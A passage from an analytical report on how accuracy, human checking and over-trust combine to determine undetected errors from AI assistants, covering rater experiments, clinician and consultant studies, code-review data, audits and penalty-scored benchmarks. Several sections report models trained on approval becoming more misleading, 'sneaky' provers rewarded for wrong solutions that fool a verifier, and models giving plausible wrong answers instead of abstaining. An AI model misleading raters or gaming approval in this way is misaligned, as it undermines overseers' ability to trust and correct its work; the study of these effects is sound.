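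No human raters took part in the corrected run, so its false-positive rate *f* and break-even weight are unknown. But wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, so undetected errors would have increased only if *f* had grown by a factor of more than 51/28, or about 1.8. In the three original setups, it grew by factors of 1.5 to 1.6. If *f* had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward, undetected errors would have dropped from about 24% of answers to 20%, and many more answers would have been correct. Undetected errors would have stayed at 24% only if raters had approved 85% of the wrong answers.

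This calculation favors training in one respect, because the starting accuracy of 49% on questions with two options was no better than guessing and left a lot of room for improvement. (The training curve in the appendix starts even lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%, which would put the factor at 2.1.) A new version of a working assistant seldom cuts its errors almost in half on tasks it already does well.

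The original authors replied that these features were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long text either, so a reward model without the story is a fair imitation of weak supervision. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The first point is partly persuasive for the reward model, although the raters in the experiment did have the passage in front of them. It doesn't explain why the model in training should answer questions about a story that isn't in its input. The paper also presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the truncation.

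The programming result is less open to doubt. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of the effect.

They also don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They accept that this has happened in products trained on users' own feedback, and the GPT-4o update is one such case. Raters did approve more of the wrong answers from these particular models, and the critique doesn't change that. It is still unknown how large the effect is under sound training and whether accuracy gains would outweigh it.

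### Higher accuracy with less readable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, and its accuracy clearly rose. Their baseline rewarded only a correct final answer and involved no human approval. As training went on, the model solved each problem in several ways within one solution, and its text became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

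In one study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts on solutions from different stages of training. They had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports "nearly twice as many errors".

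To counter this, the team developed a method called checkability training. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model then plays two roles. It is rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The next verifier also trains on these solutions, so tricks that worked in one round tend to fail in the next. After several rounds, people checked the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training.

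The drawback was lower accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% after checkability training and 80% after training for correctness alone. OpenAI says checkability training achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply the model started at about 40%.

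The share of wrong answers then fell from 60% to 20%, so undetected errors would have increased only if *f* had more than tripled. The published rater results combine approvals of wrong solutions with rejections of correct ones, so they can't be used to calculate *f* or an exact break-even weight. The table below gives a rough calculation that assumes the rates of both mistakes doubled. It uses the approximate accuracies above and an invented starting rate of 15% for each mistake.

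| Share of all answers | Before training | Trained for correctness | Trained for checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *a* | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Raters' error on each kind of solution | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Correct and approved | 34% | 56% | 51% |
| Undetected errors, *u* | 9% | 6% | 6% |

On these assumptions, training for correctness beats the original model at every weight, even though it makes solutions harder to check. It also matches checkability training on undetected errors and gives more usable answers, though the advantage in usable answers depends on the invented figure. If raters had started out rejecting more than 20% of the correct solutions, checkability training would give more usable answers for the same number of undetected errors.

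The extra mistakes may not have been spread evenly, however. If the two kinds of mistake started out equally common and the whole increase came from approving wrong solutions, *f* would roughly triple and undetected errors would stay about the same. Raters' accuracy also dropped most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, which is where most of its wrong answers are. But raters were told to judge the whole solution, while the answer key covered only the final number. A rater who rejected an incomprehensible solution that ended with the right number was counted as mistaken, so part of the increase probably came from rejecting correct answers.

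The sample adds more uncertainty. Kirchner and colleagues needed a correct and a wrong solution to each problem, so they left out the problems that the model always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the total. The rates therefore don't cover the problems that were hardest for the model, which people may have been worse at checking.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to preference training. With enough of this training, the model's accuracy fell below 20%. In a pilot with ten raters, the raters' ability to judge its solutions didn't change significantly from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have hidden a change.

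### One model to solve and another to explain

The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made it too high by using the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested having one model solve the problem and a second make the solution readable.

Kim and Lee built such a system with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older and much weaker model. They trained the solver only for correctness and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school mathematics problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A model that did both jobs at once got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee note that their one-step version didn't reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of that gap.

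If the translation also made errors easier to spot, the combined system would be better than the solver alone at every weight, because it would lose almost no accuracy. But Kim and Lee used no human raters. They report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured, which can also be true of wrong solutions.

The reward for translating wrong answers is a reason for caution. The translator writes several versions of each solution, and the verifier scores how convincing they are. When the solver is wrong, the reward penalizes the most convincing versions, but it penalizes versions with below-average scores more, so training doesn't push the translator to make a wrong answer look wrong. Only an experiment with people could show whether *f* goes up or down.

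### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Undetected errors can also increase when raters get no worse at spotting them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, with the GPT models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

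Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were correct more often. The instruction-trained models also gave many more incorrect answers than the raw models, because they hardly ever avoided a question. The early models' failures were often obvious because the output wasn't an answer at all. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead.

In a second part of the study, volunteers judged whether responses were correct, incorrect or avoidant. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that they typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as right. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty at which this rarely happened, and found one only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. People knew which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them.

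The paper charts these mistakes by difficulty but doesn't give each model's false-positive rate, so the break-even weight between two versions is unknown. An invented example shows what that weight might look like.

| Per 1,000 questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 600 |
| Avoided questions | 500 | 50 |
| Incorrect answers | 200 | 350 |
| Undetected errors if raters approve 10% of incorrect answers | 20 | 35 |
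| Undetected errors if raters approve 40% of incorrect answers | 80 | 140 |

If raters approve 90% of the correct answers from both models, the new one gives 270 more usable answers. The break-even weight is 270/15 = 18 if they approve 10% of incorrect answers, and 270/60 = 4.5 if they approve 40%. This trade-off is real, unlike the one Wen and colleagues seemed to find. Someone with an error weight of 3 should choose the new model in either case, while someone with a weight of 10 needs to know what share of incorrect answers the raters approve.

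Avoided questions also affect the false-positive rate. If they count as wrong answers that raters reject, and raters approve 10% of each model's incorrect answers, *f* is 20/700, or about 3%, for the old model and 35/400, or about 9%, for the new one. The rate roughly triples even though raters are as good at spotting an incorrect answer as before. An experimenter who records avoided questions separately can distinguish this effect from an increase in how persuasive the model's errors are.

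The volunteers were mostly not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length. A specialist might catch more errors in science questions. When AI models did the checking in *Variation in Verification* (2025), two reasoning models still had trouble catching errors made by capable models. Like people, they also missed more errors on hard problems.

### Satisfaction measured without a count of errors

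Two studies from 2025 come closer to how people use assistants, but they don't measure the four outcomes. *Machine Bullshit* compared a model before and after preference training on questions from an online marketplace. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, these kinds of language increased by about 4% to 10%.

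Misleading language doesn't always mean an undetected error, because an answer with a weasel word can still be correct, and a reader may notice the vagueness and discount it. The figures don't give a break-even weight without accuracy and raters' verdicts on the same answers. They do show that satisfaction rose together with a fault that the raters apparently didn't penalise.

*RLHS* (2025) had participants shop with an assistant's help. They decided whether to buy an item and immediately rated the assistant. Then they learned more about how the purchase would turn out, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep or return the item. A model trained on ratings given in simulated hindsight did better on every measure than one trained on immediate ratings, including on tasks it hadn't been trained for.

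The share of buyers who return an item only partly measures the errors they missed when they bought it. It leaves out mistakes that nobody discovers, and it includes returns where the advice was correct but the buyer didn't like the item. To compare the two models at different error weights, an experimenter would also have to determine which recommendations were correct and count the good purchases that people turned down.

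## Studies of people checking and using an assistant's work

Paid raters in an experiment have to judge every answer. People who use an assistant at work can read each line, skim, or pass the answer on unread, depending partly on how reliable they think the assistant is. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, users will probably check it less, so the false-positive rate *f*, the share of wrong answers that people approve, can rise even though the mistakes are no harder to spot. A value of *f* measured in a rater experiment may therefore be quite wrong for ordinary use, where people decide how carefully to check.

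### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would check. Unlike the user in the accept-or-solve model of Bansal and colleagues, who never checks a recommendation, Lijo's user can check for any length of time. A share *q* of the assistant's drafts contains an error, so *q* here is 1 − *a*. If a draft has an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

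*s*(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s. It describes a search in which the next minute is as likely to succeed as the last one, provided the error is there and the searcher hasn't found it yet. After κ minutes the person will have found 63% of errors, and after twice as long 86%.

An error that the person finds takes *R* minutes to repair. One that gets through costs *c* minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The expected cost of a draft is therefore

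*V* + *q*[*s*(*V*)*R* + (1 − *s*(*V*))*c*]

It pays to continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average. The saving from the next minute is *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × e^(−*V*/κ), which shrinks as the search goes on. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best stopping time:

*V* = κ ln(*q* / *q*\*), with *q*\* = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. The threshold *q*\* is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, and the person should use the drafts unread. If a missed error wasted only an hour, the threshold would rise to 10%.

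Above the threshold, the chance of missing an error is e^(−*V*/κ), which equals *q*\*/*q*. This is the false-positive rate. Multiplying it by *q* gives the undetected-error share, *u*, and the *q* cancels:

*u* = *q* × *q*\*/*q* = *q*\*

A well-informed checker thus lets errors through at the same rate however good the model is. The checker stops when the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to 0.85%. That threshold depends only on the costs, so a worse model only makes the checking take longer.

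| Drafts with an error, *q* | Minutes of checking | False-positive rate, *f* | Undetected errors, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 | 2.1% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

As the model's error rate falls from 40% to 1%, *f* rises fortyfold and users are no worse off. They use the whole improvement to save time.

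The result also suggests that a new version is risky if its errors are harder to find. In this model, the number of undetected errors above the threshold depends on the time needed to find an error, but not on accuracy. In the running example, the old version gets 40% of answers wrong and the new one 30%. If errors take 5 minutes to find in both, the expected loss per draft falls from 28.3 minutes to 25.8 with the new version. If the new version's errors are more polished and take 5.7 minutes to find, that improvement disappears. If they take 10 minutes, the expected loss is 41.7 minutes per draft, and users miss twice as many errors as with the old version, although they check for longer.

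These figures depend on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one error that matters, the checker never raises a false alarm, and every repair works. Lijo also assumes that people decide in advance how long to read. If they instead stop at the first error they find, the undetected share rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error to 0.84% when 2% do, so slightly more errors go undetected with a better model. The share is not constant under other search formulas either. The constant rate is best treated as a rough tendency, and nobody has yet tested it on people.

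### Trusting the assistant too much

The calculation assumes that people know how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose they think errors are *g* times rarer than they are. They then check for less time and let through *g* times as many errors, and the extra cost per draft is

κ(*g* − 1 − ln *g*)

as long as they still check at all. With *g* = 10 and the same costs as before, the person finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has paid for the additional errors. The undetected share goes from 0.85% to 8.5%. Excessive caution is cheaper. Someone who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes 7 minutes per draft. The exact amounts depend on the search formula, but Lijo proves that over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer undetected errors, whatever the formula.

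Even mild over-trust can change which version is the better choice. Suppose users in the running example judge the old model correctly but overrate the new one. The new model's gain in accuracy is worth about 2.4 minutes per draft, but this benefit disappears when *g* reaches 2.3, as it would if users believed the new model was wrong 13% of the time when the true figure was 30%.

People have a reason to cut checking short, because it soon takes up most of the time a task still requires. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the result. If the expert reviews every output, even an instant model that never fails can make the work only 3.7 times faster.

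Whether users overrate a new version depends on how they learn from its successes and failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a correct diagram. If they cared only about the expected payment, these bids would mean they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% they had just seen. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked gambling, which could explain why the bids were low overall. But a 40-point difference in the tool's success rate changed bids by the equivalent of only 12 points.

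People who adjust this slowly would check an improved model more than necessary. The greater danger is that they would keep trusting an assistant after an update made it worse at something they relied on it for. However, the bids measure willingness to use a tool and don't directly show how carefully people would check its output.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the theory with AI models instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that another model had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures on three companies, taken from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours,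 so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs (27 minutes out of 600) had an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer did roughly what the costs implied. At a rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or above it checked every line. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the theory predicts that lookups increase gradually as the error rate rises.

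Lijo then gave the reviewer the same 40 briefs twice, once with the true share that had an error, 30%, and once with a stated share of 3%. The reviewer let no errors through when told the true rate. When told 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Those were nine of the 12 briefs that had an error, so *f* rose from zero to 75%. Using the experiment's time values, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from errors.

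The reviewer still recognised errors when it looked. Across all versions of this test, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews in which it had not looked up such a line. A warning to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

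An AI model's tendency to follow the prices in its prompt is weak evidence about how people behave, because people rarely have such prices and get tired or bored. The result is more relevant to companies that use one model to review another. The experiment also couldn't test the constant rate of undetected errors, because a full check of nine lookups always exposed the planted error.

### Consultants on a task the model handled badly

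*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known human experiment on this subject. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompt writing. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better solutions. The researchers also included one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo sets out the results for that task.

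| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants with AI were faster and more often wrong, as Lijo's model predicts for people who trust too much. The group that also received an introduction to prompting did worst. Dividing the time saved by the increase in wrong answers gives 49 minutes saved per additional error with GPT-4 alone and 47 minutes with the introduction. AI was worth using on this task only if undoing a wrong answer took less time than that, which seems unlikely for advice to a client.

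The result doesn't prove over-trust. As Lijo notes, a participant who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might also have checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. The researchers also picked the task for its difficulty, so we can't infer from it how often such tasks come up. Suppose that one task in ten is like this, that all tasks take about 38 minutes without AI, and that AI adds no errors on the other nine. The break-even time per error then rises from 49 minutes to about 11 hours. A firm would need to know its own mix of tasks to judge whether GPT-4 had helped. It would also have to redo the assessment for today's models, which fail on different tasks.

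### Doctors given wrong advice

In medicine, researchers have planted errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the errors came after a run of correct suggestions meant to build trust, much as if an update had made a trusted assistant worse, the study probably shows the effect of wrong suggestions near its strongest.

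Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group could consult the original recommendations, and the other could consult a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

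Reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the group given flawed advice was still right about 62% of the time on the other three, so the wrong advice led to roughly 29 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

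The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI. It therefore shows the damage done by an error, but not whether the physicians would have done better without the assistant. A wrong diagnosis also doesn't always mean that the physician believed the advice, since some would have misdiagnosed the case anyway.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured estimate of the recommendation's accuracy. Three other language models from different families supplied the estimates. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points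 higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain fits the checking model. People who know only that the overall error rate is 50% have reason to check every case equally hard, while warnings on particular cases let them focus on likely errors. But the trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the gain. The estimates would also help less if the other models made the same mistakes as the assistant, because those mistakes would then appear with a green light.

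### Experts who had already made up their minds

Checkers might do better if they formed their own view first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with planted errors, each at least two points from the original.

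The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They were also better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). Although they had just watched the video and written down their own score, they let more than half of the errors pass, with some giving a neutral answer rather than agreeing.

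Few of these missed errors affected the final scores, because the experts seldom changed their minds. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Judging first seems to limit both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from good advice. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and some of that drop could come from rating the same video twice. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without an assistant.

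The researchers in all these experiments set high error rates. Errors affected about a quarter of the scores that *EduPanel* analysed, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the physicians' cases. Participants who notice several errors become suspicious. Lijo also cites research on visual search in which people often missed items because they were rare. Users of an assistant that is wrong one time in 50 may therefore overlook a larger share of its errors than these experts did. The experiments give a fair idea of what happens when people meet an error, but not of *u* in everyday work.

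### What reverted code changes leave out

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it.

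The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly over the same period. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-written change. The company appeared to get twice as much code with no loss of quality.

But the checking had also changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. People looked less closely at all code, not just AI-written code. For the same author, month and size of change, AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

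*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had written on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes made without AI was 46%. Changes made with AI were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points.

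A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead, and some faults surface only after the study ends. Others only make the code harder to maintain. Most importantly, unnoticed faults don't lead to reverts, so less checking can keep the revert rate low. In this example with invented figures, the revert rate stays the same although the code gets worse.

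| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Share of faults that someone notices | one half | one third |
| Reverts | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Faults still in the product | 20 | 80 |

He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but rightly say that they can't rule out hidden costs. The decline in checking doesn't prove harm either. In Lijo's model, people should check less as the assistant improves, so the company's reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code. Records of what people happened to notice can't show whether the reviewers were doing this or trusting the assistant too much.

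### Auditing approved work

To tell the two apart, someone has to compare a random sample of approved work with ground truth, without knowing which version of the assistant produced it. They can then estimate *u* from that sample and the approval rate. In the running example, an auditor would need about 390 approved answers from each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that *u* had risen from 12% to 18%, or about 550 from each if the sample were drawn from all answers.

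Stopping the checks altogether requires a different audit, of drafts that nobody has corrected yet. If a share *q* of all drafts is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*n*. When this chance is below 5%, a clean sample is good evidence that the true error rate is lower than *q*. Solving for *n* gives a simple rule:

*n* ≈ 3 / *q*

Auditors need to check about 30 drafts without finding an error to show that fewer than 10% are wrong, about 300 to show that fewer than 1% are, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. For the example's threshold of 0.85%, Lijo gives the exact number as 352. A single error in the sample raises that number to about 560. If the auditors overlook a fifth of all errors, they need about 440 clean drafts instead of 352. The result applies only to the kind of task they sampled and the version they tested, so they have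 to start again after an update.

Lijo's own experiment includes a case where the audit would have justified dropping the review. The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking was worthwhile only at error rates above 4.5%. On 20 of these sets of filings, having one model write and another review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and the review corrected nothing.

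*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before adopting an AI model, hospitals audit it and their unaided clinicians on the same cases to see how far their errors overlap. A new version could be more accurate but harder to supervise if its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Rare, serious errors take much larger samples to measure than common ones.

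For a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest auditing about 1,000 cases, which would contain ten such harms on average. Measuring the overlap, meaning how often the clinician and the model are both wrong on the same case, takes far more. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. Both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases if the errors were independent, but both are wrong in 1.5%. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the interval around the estimate includes that limit. They calculate that a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

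## Benchmarks that charge for wrong answers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers compare new versions mostly on benchmarks, where software scores thousands of answers. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model loses nothing by guessing. A few newer benchmarks score a wrong answer below a refusal. In effect, they treat every wrong answer as an undetected error and every refusal as a warning that the user heeds.

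### A penalty set by a confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that accuracy scores reward guessing, propose a simple rule. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). For a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

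*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the score is plain accuracy.

The penalty is the same odds as the error weight *w* in net benefit, so the score is the net benefit for a user who believes every answer. Such a user avoids errors only when the model refuses to answer.

Telling the model the threshold matters because answering at 60% confidence is sensible when a mistake loses one point but reckless when it loses nine. An instruction to be careful doesn't specify which penalty applies.

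### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares AI models, runs a benchmark with a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its score as

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Refusals and partly correct answers count as zero. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The model has no web search or other tools, and it is instructed to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answers.

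A penalty of 1 suits a user with a confidence threshold of 50%. Many of the penalties people might use at work are much higher. For example, a lawyer who needs nine citations in ten to be right would use a penalty of 9.

Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation that a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. That score seems right, because zero is the value of using no answers. On these questions, most of the models would have left a user worse off than having no answers, if the user believed everything and lost as much from a mistake as they gained from a correct answer. However, the questions were hard, and Jackson and colleagues had filtered them by trying them on models from many laboratories. The same models would do much better on everyday questions.

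The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Multiplying it by 1 − *a* gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, just as multiplying the false-positive rate by 1 − *a* gives the undetected-error share. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both answered 39% of questions correctly. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly.

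The hallucination rate is easy to misread. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but it is a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers and refuses most questions. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would answer 8% of the remaining 95% incorrectly, or 7.6% of the total, so a user would get more wrong answers than right ones.

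### Where two current models change places

The current version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum reasoning setting, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. It is wrong on about 12% of questions and refuses or gives a partial answer on the other 9%. At the next two settings down, it answers 78% and 77% correctly, for net scores of 65 and 64. The extra reasoning seems to have added correct answers without adding wrong ones, so apart from price and waiting time, the maximum setting is better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

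Comparing Fable with Gemini 4 Argon is harder. Fable's hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21), while Gemini's at its high setting is 4%. Fable is more accurate, however. Its three settings have the three best net scores, so Gemini's net score is at most 64, which at a 4% hallucination rate means it answers at most about 65% of questions correctly. The penalty at which their order flips is the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in wrong ones, so it depends on how far below 65% Gemini's accuracy is.

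| Gemini's accuracy | Gemini's wrong answers | Penalty at which the order flips | Same penalty as a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 35% | 2.6% | 4.7 | 82% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 6.7 | 87% |

Fable is better below the penalty in the third column, and Gemini is better above it. Rounding in the published scores could move these penalties somewhat, but a user who needs to be 90% sure should prefer Gemini in every row. Fable is worse than no assistant once the penalty passes about 6.6, and at a penalty of 9 it would score −29. The leaderboard uses a penalty of 1 and ranks Fable first, which is the wrong choice for this user.

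Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, but not as a net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. With these weights, a model's score can fall when the model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now refuses, and made the same number of mistakes. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14 points. The net loss is tiny, but a sensible score would have gone up. The score falls because the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and that denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. For the same reason, *f* alone can't rank two versions of an assistant.

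### A different cost for each question

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, so that a wrong dose of medicine can be penalized more than a wrong film title. Half of the questions are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets, including ones on medicine, law and coding. The other half call for a refusal because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Asking for the missing information or correcting the premise also counts as refusing.

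| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | +1 | −*L* | −*C* |
| **Unanswerable question** | not possible | −*L* | +1 |

*C* is the penalty for an unnecessary refusal, after which the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. Lei and colleagues set it at 2.

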